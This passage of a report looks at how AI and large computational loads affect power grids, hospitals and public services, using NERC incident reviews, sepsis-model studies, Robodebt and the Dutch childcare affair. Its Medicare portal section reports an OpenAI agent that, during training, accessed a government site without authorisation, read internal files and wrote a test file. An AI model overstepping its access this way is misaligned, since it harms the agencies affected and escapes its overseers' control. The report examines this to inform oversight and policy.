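The best-documented incident began in Virginia at about seven in the evening on 10 July 2024, when a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment disconnected the line and then automatically reconnected it, as it usually does, because many faults clear on their own. This fault was permanent, so each reconnection caused another short circuit. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, there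 were six short circuits in 82 seconds, and the grid's own protection worked correctly throughout. Each short circuit lasted less than a tenth of a second and pulled the local voltage down to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

Data centres use batteries or flywheels to keep their computers running through such dips. Many of these systems return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers, but systems at some of the data centres also counted disturbances. Typically, three disturbances within a minute make such a site switch to backup power and stay there until someone reconnects it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. In total, about 1,500 MW disconnected, all of it through the customers' own equipment.

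A sudden loss of demand leaves the grid with too much power. Generators speed up slightly, which raises the frequency, and voltage rises because less power is flowing through the lines. In this case the frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage peaked at 7 per cent above its nominal level, and operators had to switch off equipment that supports voltage. NERC concluded that neither change had threatened reliability. It was more concerned about future events, because operators had long planned for the sudden loss of a large power plant but not for losing so many customers at once.

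Each data centre had protected itself sensibly, but Shalin Savalia argues in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary in Power Magazine, that the industry copied the same designs from campus to campus, so the sites now disconnect together. Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, wants data centre companies to coordinate their settings with the grid before regulators do it for them. Amazon has an obvious interest in that outcome, but the technical explanation fits NERC's findings. The simultaneous disconnections also resemble the shared forecast error, in which a manageable problem grows because many organisations react to it in the same way.

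The incidents have become larger. About 1,500 MW of load disconnected in the same part of Virginia in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW disconnected, the largest such loss experienced by PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and all or part of twelve other states. Demand across PJM's area fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW.

The 2026 incident also included a small chain reaction. A line failed, and 2,970 MW of data centre load switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, and the disturbance caused a second group of data centres, with 1,099 MW of load, to disconnect as well. The chain reaction went no further. PJM cut generation and brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, compared with the thirty that NERC's standards allow, and reported no significant effect on reliability. The incident is a documented case of one group of data centres causing another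 to disconnect, an effect that had previously been hard to demonstrate.

Data centres can also disturb the grid while they stay connected. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports significant oscillations that develop within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. AI training can produce such oscillations because thousands of chips alternate together between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls at the same time.

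### What NERC has required since 2024

NERC has so far directed its demands at grid companies. It created a task force on large loads in August 2024 and then issued recommendations, with answers due by 28 January 2026, according to Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*. The answers showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for computational loads.

On 4 May 2026 NERC issued an alert at its highest level. It was only the third in the organisation's history, as Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) notes. The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven "essential actions". Grid companies should, for example:

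- collect each data centre's protection settings and model how it would react to a fault
- test new sites, where possible, by raising and lowering the voltage by 10 per cent with the computers running
- review a site again if its use changes significantly, for instance from cryptocurrency mining to AI training
- install recorders that capture what a site does during a disturbance

The essential actions are not compulsory, despite their name. Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for not taking the actions unless they also break an existing standard.

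NERC's standards do not apply to the owners of data centres. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) proposes to change this by creating a new category of registered company. The draft threshold is 20 MW of demand, which would include many sites far smaller than the campuses of the largest technology companies.

Dissatisfied with voluntary timelines, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC on 16 July 2026, six days before the largest disconnection, to submit a first set of enforceable standards by 31 December. PJM expects these to leave out the most direct remedy, a minimum voltage or frequency disturbance that a data centre must ride through without disconnecting. NERC will probably add that requirement in 2027. Texas has moved faster, and its ride-through rules took effect on 1 August 2026, according to Power Magazine.

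## Health care: wrong outputs, lost skills and interrupted services

Hospitals depend more than power grids on their staff to handle failures. A grid has spare generation to absorb a wrong forecast, while hospital staff have to overrule bad recommendations and keep working when the software goes down. AI can weaken that protection. A model may make errors on patients unlike those in its training data, clinicians may follow its wrong recommendations, and after long use they may lose some of the skill they need to work without it. Researchers have documented these model errors much better than the loss of skill.

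### A sepsis model that missed two cases in three

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but its early signs resemble those of many other illnesses. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose records software runs in more than half of American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

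In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model, using records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the university's own hospitals. They ignored any score that came after a clinician had acted, when a warning is of little use. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, about 7 per cent. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. Clinicians had failed to give antibiotics in time in only 183 of the cases it caught.

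Epic had reported much better performance, at 76 to 83 per cent, than the 63 per cent the Michigan team found. These figures are the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so guessing would achieve 50 per cent. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. The company had used billing codes to identify cases and dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened. A model built this way can do well by picking up signs that a doctor is already worried. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the clinically useful one.

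Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from independent tests of the first version ranged from 47 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, to 83 per cent. One likely reason is that hospitals treat different kinds of patients. A referral hospital treats many transplant and cancer patients whose blood counts are abnormal before any infection starts, and a model trained on data from few such patients may make wrong predictions for them.

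The 2021 result no longer applies to hospitals that have updated. In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can retrain on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, all of which had retrained it. It scored between 82 and 92 per cent and performed better than the old version at every site. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still ran the original.

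Retraining did not remove the differences between hospitals. To catch 60 per cent of cases, one site had to set its alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or receive too many alerts. The model performed worst at the two sites that were single large referral hospitals. It also gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, and 30 per cent of sepsis patients at Michigan met the criteria for sepsis before then.

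### Why most alerts are false

A model can be fairly accurate and still be wrong in most of its alerts, because most patients do not have the condition. The share of alerts that are correct is

sp ÷ (sp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of patients who have the condition, s is the share of those patients whom the model flags (its sensitivity), and f is the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake.

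Patient Safety Solutions, which publishes a column on medical errors, reports that the first Epic model in the Michigan study flagged 33 per cent of hospital stays with sepsis and 17 per cent of those without it. Of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis, and the model flagged 22 of these and 159 of the other 934. Only 22 of the 181 alerts, or 12 per cent, were correct, so staff had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

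The same model would do better or worse on wards with more or less sepsis:

| Share of patients with sepsis | Correct alerts per 1,000 stays | False alerts per 1,000 stays | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66 | 136 | 33% |
| 6.6% | 22 | 159 | 12% |
| 2% | 7 | 167 | 4% |

The table isolates one effect, though in practice sensitivity and false alarms would also vary between wards. That effect alone is enough to show why a supplier's figures from an intensive care unit are a poor guide to performance in an emergency department.

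The second version performs better, but most of its alerts are still wrong. At the setting that caught 60 per cent of cases, Wong and colleagues found that 13 to 26 per cent of alerts were correct, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old version. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, without showing clinicians the scores. One setting caught 82 per cent of cases, but only 11.4 per cent of its alerts were correct. That share also depends on how sepsis is defined. Under the research definition, 2.9 per cent of patients had it. Under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure, only 1.2 per cent did, which lowered the share of correct alerts to about 7 per cent.

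A tool can be useful even if few of its alerts are correct. Checking nine patients to find one with sepsis may be well worth a nurse's time, given that Dutta and colleagues cite a 4 per cent rise in mortality for each hour's delay in treatment. But staff at the four health systems would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that would develop within the next 12 hours, and people who see that many false alarms start to dismiss the real ones. It is still unclear whether the new version saves lives, because Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths.

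### When clinicians follow a wrong answer

Staff may also trust a model too readily, which researchers call automation bias. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, describes it as deferring to an algorithm over other available evidence, perhaps because its answer seems more objective or easier to defend. Emergency departments at night have many inexperienced clinicians and many staff who are short of time, and the society considers the risk greater for both groups.

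Fear of blame may also make agreeing with the AI look like the safer choice. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University of London quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that a doctor who overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision.

Having a doctor review every result is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a small drop in vigilance can greatly increase the number of errors that reach patients. Suppose a model misreads 20 in every 1,000 scans and the radiologist who checks them notices 18 of the errors, so two wrong results reach patients. If the radiologist comes to trust the model and notices only ten, ten wrong results reach patients, five times as many, although the model is no worse than before.

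Experiments support the idea, but they are early. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two. In one, clinicians looking for breast cancer on mammograms detected less when they expected help from AI. In the other, doctors moved their eyes less during bowel examinations when AI was switched on. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, warns of the same problem among people who scan hearts. The only specific remedy it recommends is keeping them actively involved.

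### Do doctors lose skills they no longer use?

Colonoscopy has an unusually clear measure of a doctor's skill, the adenoma detection rate. The doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, small growths that can become cancer. The rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

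Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it after getting used to it. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

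The trial assigned AI to examinations at random by date, but the before-and-after comparison was not randomised. The study is therefore observational, and other changes that winter could account for the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that hurried or tired doctors might have found less. He also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill, rather than change a habit, in three months.

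The patients also differed. Those in the later group were slightly younger, and younger people have far fewer adenomas, but more of them were men, who have more. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found the drop, although they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded. They also acknowledge that the largest falls came at centres with unusually high rates beforehand, and that those rates might have fallen anyway.

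With the AI switched on, doctors in the later period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which is also below the 28.4 per cent before the software was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made less attentive. But the rate would also fall both with and without AI if the later patients had fewer adenomas or if everybody was working faster. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

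A Norwegian trial has since failed to find a lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a somewhat cruder measure, was 29.7 per cent before AI and 30.0 per cent after its removal. Among the six experienced doctors, it fell from 28.3 to 27.2 per cent, a change well within the range of chance. Three of the six improved and three got worse.

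The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be real but temporary. Even a temporary effect would matter to a hospital that loses its AI without warning, because its staff would have to perform well without it from the first day. The Polish study is closer to that situation.

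*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a comment in the journal *Endoscopy*, reports that a three-year Japanese study also found no decline in unassisted detection. More troublingly, the comment notes that doctors in the study found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. It suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. That would be an AI failure during normal use rather than a loss of skill, but the data are again observational.

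Deskilling in medicine is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence only in the Polish study. The researchers who ran that study themselves called it "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors who practise one task less may be using their attention better elsewhere, much as people do with calculators. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it would need without the AI. They want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular work with it switched off.

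### What health authorities have identified

The World Health Organization's European office has focused on the gap between the use of AI in health care and the rules governing it. The office surveyed 50 of the 53 countries in its region. WHO/Europe's *Is your doctor’s AI safe?* (2025) reports that 64 per cent already used AI to assist diagnosis and half used chatbots to engage or support patients. Only 8 per cent had liability standards that settle who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. The office warns that biased or incomplete data can lead to missed diagnoses and wrong treatment. Free Malaysia Today's *Stronger safeguards needed as AI healthcare grows, says WHO Europe* (2025) also lists skill erosion as a risk. A later report on the European Union, summarised in UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*, found that most of the 27 member states already use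 AI tools in clinical settings.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many diagnostic models. Its draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices covers both accidental faults, such as accuracy that drifts as patients or equipment change, and deliberate attacks, such as tampering with training data.

Connected devices can also cause a model to produce wrong outputs, even if nobody tampers with the model itself. In the same month, the FDA warned hospitals about a bedside monitor made by the Chinese company Contec, in which CISA had found a hidden function that could let outsiders take control of the device. The FDA knew of no injuries. The flaw was unrelated to AI, but a sepsis model calculates its scores partly from vital signs, so a falsified heart rate could produce a false score.

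Note-taking systems record a consultation and draft the clinical note. NHS England's guidance of April 2025 warns of inaccurate output and treats tools that summarise, rather than only transcribe, as likely medical devices. The distinction is sensible because a summary can leave things out. If a draft gives a dose of 50 milligrams when the patient said 15, and a busy doctor signs it, the next doctor will see no sign in the record that software wrote it.

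Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to review its rules for AI. Of the 761 responses to the commission's call for evidence, 73 per cent disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such calls tend to have complaints, so the figure does not measure general opinion. The commission published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) on 10 September 2026, with the government's response to follow later. It called for new tools to be introduced in stages, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026).

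Cybersecurity bodies look at the same systems from the hospital's side. In November 2025 the Health Sector Coordinating Council, through which American health companies and government agencies plan for cyber threats, previewed AI guidance that covers medical devices and outside suppliers, among other subjects. The guidance complements device regulation, which assesses products individually. Approving a stroke detector as accurate enough to sell does not establish whether a particular hospital could manage for a week without it.

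### When a clinical error becomes an infrastructure problem

Under the consequence test, a harmful medical error threatens critical infrastructure only if it seriously reduces a population's access to safe care. Three hypothetical cases show where that threshold might lie.

In the first case, an AI tool misses a stroke on one scan, the radiologist agrees with it, and the patient is left disabled. The harm is grave, but the hospital can treat the next patient as before. This is a patient safety matter, which the hospital should investigate and the device regulator should compare with other reports. If an intruder had altered the scan, it would also be a crime and a security failure, but it would still be a patient safety matter, because the intruder's motive does not change how many people lose care.

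In the second, harder case, a supplier sends a faulty update to 700 hospitals, and their sepsis model begins to misread one laboratory value. If each hospital loses ten correct warnings a week and doctors spot 95 per cent of those patients anyway, 350 patients a week get treatment late across all the hospitals, an average of one every two weeks at each. No hospital closes, and probably none would notice the change in its own figures.

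Legal definitions fit this case badly. American law refers to the "incapacity or destruction" of a system, but all 700 hospitals are still working. It still seems right to treat the update as an infrastructure problem, because no hospital can see or fix it alone. Somebody has to pool the hospitals' data, recognise the pattern and get the supplier to withdraw the update everywhere. If one hospital had made the same mistake while retraining its own copy, its staff could have dealt with it.

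In the third case, an outage closes emergency departments. A hospital has three radiologists who can each read 12 scans an hour with AI and eight without, and doctors order 30 scans an hour. The team can read 36 scans an hour with AI, which is enough to keep up, but only 24 during an outage, so the queue grows by six scans an hour. After eight hours, 48 scans are waiting, which would take the team two hours to read, and the emergency department starts sending ambulances elsewhere. The radiologists may be as skilled as ever, but the hospital no longer employs enough of them to work without the software.

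Whether an emergency department closure counts as an infrastructure problem depends on whether ambulances can take patients elsewhere. A city with five emergency departments may cope if one closes, but it will not if all five rely on the same service and close when it fails. In a remote district, one closure is enough to count, although Australia's statute would not cover a country hospital without an intensive care unit.

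No public case matches this one exactly, but other computer failures have disrupted emergency care. In May 2024, a ransomware attack on Ascension, a large American hospital chain, forced staff back to paper records, and several of its hospitals diverted ambulances. There are also early signs that hospitals depend on AI itself. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both sepsis models silently, side by side, but could not because the hospitals were "dependent on these models for clinical care".

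To shorten the radiologists' queue, the hospital needs extra radiologists it can call in or an agreed rule for which scans can wait. Regular practice with the AI switched off would not shorten the queue.

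## Public services: benefits, records and emergency response

An ambulance can often go to another hospital when one emergency department closes, but someone whose benefit payment stops usually has no other agency to turn to. Public services also depend largely on decisions and records, so an automated system can do serious harm there even when every computer works normally. This happened in Australia and the Netherlands, where governments wrongly demanded money from large numbers of people.

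### What AI does in public services

Many benefit systems that newspapers call AI are ordinary programs that apply fixed rules, such as an income limit. A machine-learning model instead derives its rules from past cases, and officials may be unable to explain why it treated two applicants differently. Since January 2026, private companies in six US states have used AI to help decide, before treatment, whether Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older Americans, will pay for certain procedures. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, argue that this programme shows the need for stronger legal limits on automated decisions. They work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that openly criticises the programme and sued the government for its records. Even apart from the group's criticism,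 the payment terms give some reason for concern, because the companies earn more when they avert more spending.

In fraud screening, a model scores claims and staff investigate the highest scores. Because fraud is rare, most flagged claims can be honest even if the model is fairly good. Most sepsis alerts are false for the same reason. Suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and the model flags 60 per cent of those and 3 per cent of the honest ones. It flags 600 fraudulent claims and 2,970 honest ones, so about five in six flagged claims are honest. A nurse does no harm by checking a patient after a false alert, but an agency that suspends payments while it investigates withholds rent money from 2,970 households that have done nothing wrong.

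Agencies also use chatbots to answer questions from the public. In 2024, New York City's chatbot for business owners gave answers that would have led employers to break the law, for instance by taking a share of their workers' tips. Someone who is wrongly told that she does not qualify for a benefit may never apply, and the agency will then have no refused claim to review.

AI can also sort, transcribe and summarise records. A mistake in a record can spread further than a mistake in one decision because other agencies reuse the data. If software enters the wrong end date for a job, the benefits office, tax office and housing department may all act on it, and correcting one copy does not correct the others.

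Software in emergency control rooms can transcribe and translate calls, suggest how urgent they are, or recommend which crew to send. In a randomised trial in Copenhagen, published in 2021, Blomberg and colleagues tested a model that analysed calls and alerted dispatchers to likely cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of cardiac arrests with the alerts and 90.5 per cent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. In earlier tests, the model alone had recognised cardiac arrests faster than dispatchers, so part of the difficulty was getting dispatchers to act on its alerts. Dispatch is also the public service most like a power grid, because errors have consequences within minutes that cannot be reversed on appeal.

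### Which of these services the official lists include

Only the American list covers all of these services. The European list is limited to central government, so it could include a national benefits agency, but it excludes public bodies working in law enforcement and therefore many police control rooms.

Australia's critical infrastructure law has no government sector, so Services Australia, which pays benefits and runs Medicare, the country's universal public health insurance scheme, is not critical infrastructure under it. A company that stores the agency's data may be, because the law covers commercial data storage for government clients. The agency still has obligations under the government's separate security rules for its own departments. But the distinction is odd if the test is what people would lose, since they would miss the same payments whether the agency or its contractor was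 at fault.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues included no benefits agencies in their interviews on unapproved AI tools in infrastructure, and they caution that other sectors may differ. Their findings may not apply to a benefits office, which holds far more personal records and has far less machinery than the sectors they studied.

### Robodebt

Services Australia, then called the Department of Human Services, ran the scheme known as Robodebt. From 2015, the scheme compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their income in tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only a total for the year or for a period of employment. The software often spread this total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned.

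A simplified example shows why this was wrong. A student earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other half. The benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above 200. She correctly reports no income and receives the full 600. The software spreads her 26,000 dollars of income evenly over the year, which gives 1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would have been only 200, so the software calculates an overpayment of 400 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and raises a debt of 5,200 dollars, although she owes nothing.

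Staff had used averaging before, but had usually checked with employers first. Robodebt removed most of that checking and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The government conceded in a 2019 court case that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. In 2021 a federal judge said the government had demanded about 1.76 billion Australian dollars in such debts from some 433,000 people. A royal commission later heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving demands.

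Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. Anyone could have checked the calculations by hand, and some officials and lawyers warned about them early on. The case is good evidence that automation can repeat a bad assumption faster than courts and tribunals can correct it, but not that opaque models are dangerous. A more accurate AI system would not have helped if managers had still required it to treat average income as actual earnings.

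### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being wrong. The model was trained on earlier applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. Lacking Dutch nationality was one factor that could raise the score. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system gave them no reasons for the scores, so they had little basis for disagreeing with it. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the processing of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

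The model only selected parents for review, and much of the harm came from what officials did next. Under the authority's strict reading of the law, a parent who had received 10,000 euros and could not prove payment of a 200-euro contribution might have to repay all 10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until 2019. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency, without using a model to select them. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, some lost their homes, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

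It is hard to say how much of this the model caused. Without it, officials would have picked other families for review, perhaps with less bias, and ruined them under the same repayment rule. With a milder rule, the model would still have discriminated, but a flagged family would have faced an intrusive review and a small bill. Blaming "the algorithm" for the whole affair understates the role of the law and the courts.

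### What auditors have found since

The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that only three met all its basic requirements. Two years later it counted 433 AI systems across 70 public bodies. Only 5 per cent of the systems appeared in the public register of algorithms, and more than half had not been assessed for risk by the bodies using them. Many of these systems handled internal paperwork and probably posed little danger, but without an assessment nobody could be sure which ones. Use has grown since, so the counts now mainly show how far oversight lagged behind adoption at the time.

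Australia's auditors found a comparable problem at the tax office, which had supplied the records used in Robodebt. Their audit, published in early 2025, found that the office's arrangements for governing AI were only partly effective and that about three-quarters of the models in use lacked a completed data ethics assessment. This does not establish that any model made wrong decisions, but an ethics assessment is one of the few points at which someone might question a method like Robodebt's use of averages to estimate fortnightly income.

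*Management of cyber security incidents*, a 2024 audit by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), concluded that Services Australia was not well placed to keep operating or recover its systems after a significant cyber incident. The audit was not about AI, but an outage would stop payments whatever its cause. Services Australia agreed to ten recommendations. According to the ANAO, 82 per cent of central government bodies had reported having an incident response plan. Two years later, an AI agent caused an unplanned test of part of these incident response arrangements.

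### The Medicare portal incident

On 23 September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, announced that an agent made by OpenAI had gained unauthorised access to a government website in June. Some reports used stronger words, such as "hacked" or "infiltrated". The site was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which holds non-sensitive statistics such as spending data, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*. It does not pay claims. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

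Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a fuller timeline, drawn from nearly 100 pages of e-mails and text messages released in November. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency, then turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access.

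OpenAI itself found the incident during a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. No public account suggests that Services Australia had noticed anything.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia | 83 |
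| 11 September | Staff find the e-mail in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator have been informed | 92 |
| 23 September | The prime minister makes the incident public | 96 |

Most of the delay came before the government knew of the incident, which OpenAI reported by e-mail four weeks after recording it. The e-mail went to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where it lay unread for almost 36 hours, and senior officials learned of it only after nine days. Reading it sooner would have saved only a day or two.

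OpenAI wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that during internal training and evaluation its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". It apologised for the access and for its response. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) adds that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of the company's public products.

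Some security researchers doubted that the agent had needed to break in. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that archived copies of the site appeared to direct ordinary visitors to a part that required no login. The files written to the server might have been charts that the site produced for everyone. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether the event was a hack "in the normal sense of the term". Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs.

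The documents released in November weaken this objection but do not fully refute it. Services Australia's staff confirmed a vulnerability, and the agent created and read back a test file, not a chart. But a badly configured website can also count as a vulnerability, so the agency's own mistakes may have made the access easy. The agent's other activity also makes an innocent explanation less likely. The research group Transluce found that agents it linked to OpenAI had used genuine attack techniques on other websites in May and June while doing ordinary data searches. OpenAI said much of that activity overlapped with cases already under review.

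In response, the government set up a taskforce. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that it also ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems. Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October about new measures to prevent a repeat. The government also plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

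The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet conducted the official review. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting of such incidents. It is also critical of the government. Procedures designed for malicious attacks did not suit an incident with no apparent malice, and officials did not consider the incident's wider implications early because they were unsure whether it was new. The review considers the incident important more for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness than for the immediate damage.

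That judgement seems fair. Nobody has reported a missed payment or a leaked medical record, so the incident does not pass the consequence test for critical infrastructure. It also does not fit neatly into the usual kinds of vulnerability. It looked to Services Australia like an attack using AI, but apparently no person intended one. OpenAI regarded it as an AI failure, but it harmed an agency that was not using the AI. Ordinary security at the agency and tighter limits on AI agents during training would each have helped.

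### Is a wrongful decision an infrastructure failure?

The portal incident did little known damage but led to a taskforce, a review and a parliamentary hearing within weeks. Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people for years, yet no security agency would have classed it as an incident. Whether this difference in response is sensible depends on the purpose of infrastructure security.

On one view, protection of a public service should cover its availability and integrity, meaning that the service runs and nobody has improperly changed its data or software. Robodebt met both conditions. The website was up, the tax records were genuine, and the software did what officials had designed it to do. If an intruder had inserted the same averaging formula, the change would have been a serious breach of integrity, even though the public would have received identical letters.

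Supporters of this view can point out that security staff need a test they can apply quickly. An engineer can establish within hours that a payment system is down, but whether Robodebt's debts were lawful was a legal question that took years and a court case to settle. Under a broader definition, security agencies would also have to judge welfare policy, which they are neither trained nor authorised to do. This might make matters worse for the people affected, because infrastructure rules often keep details of weaknesses secret, for good reason, while a person fighting a false debt needs the agency to disclose how it calculated the sum.

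The other view starts from the consequence test. A benefits agency that wrongly refuses benefits is not performing its function, however reliable its servers are. Suppose an outage delays payments to a million people by three days, while a faulty model cuts off 20,000 eligible people for a year. The outage causes three million person-days without payment, and the model causes 7.3 million. Those 20,000 people are also likely to run out of savings and help from relatives long before the year ends. A country that counts only the outage will spend its money on spare servers and have no way to detect the larger loss.

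Appeals are the usual remedy for wrongful decisions, but each appeal corrects only one case. If 20,000 people appeal against the same wrong decision and a tribunal can hear 100 cases a week, the last person waits almost four years. As with the faulty update to hospitals' sepsis models, somebody has to recognise the pattern and correct every case at once.

Under the narrow view, an international text would commit governments to protecting public services from attack, sharing warnings and keeping backups. Governments could agree to this fairly easily, because none would be admitting that its own policies might be the threat. The broader view would add testing before use, notice to the people affected, review by someone with the power to overrule the system, and a way to suspend it when the same error keeps appearing. Governments that regard welfare as a domestic matter would probably resist,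 and a text that tried to cover everything might commit them to very little.

The EU AI Act suggests a workable compromise. It classifies systems that decide eligibility for public benefits or prioritise emergency calls as high-risk, but lists them separately from critical infrastructure. This keeps questions of entitlement away from the security agencies without treating them as less serious. An international text could likewise name wrongful decisions at scale as a separate danger to essential services. If it promised only to protect the "integrity" of public services without defining the word, a government could run another scheme like Robodebt and still claim to comply.

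## Attacks on infrastructure that use AI

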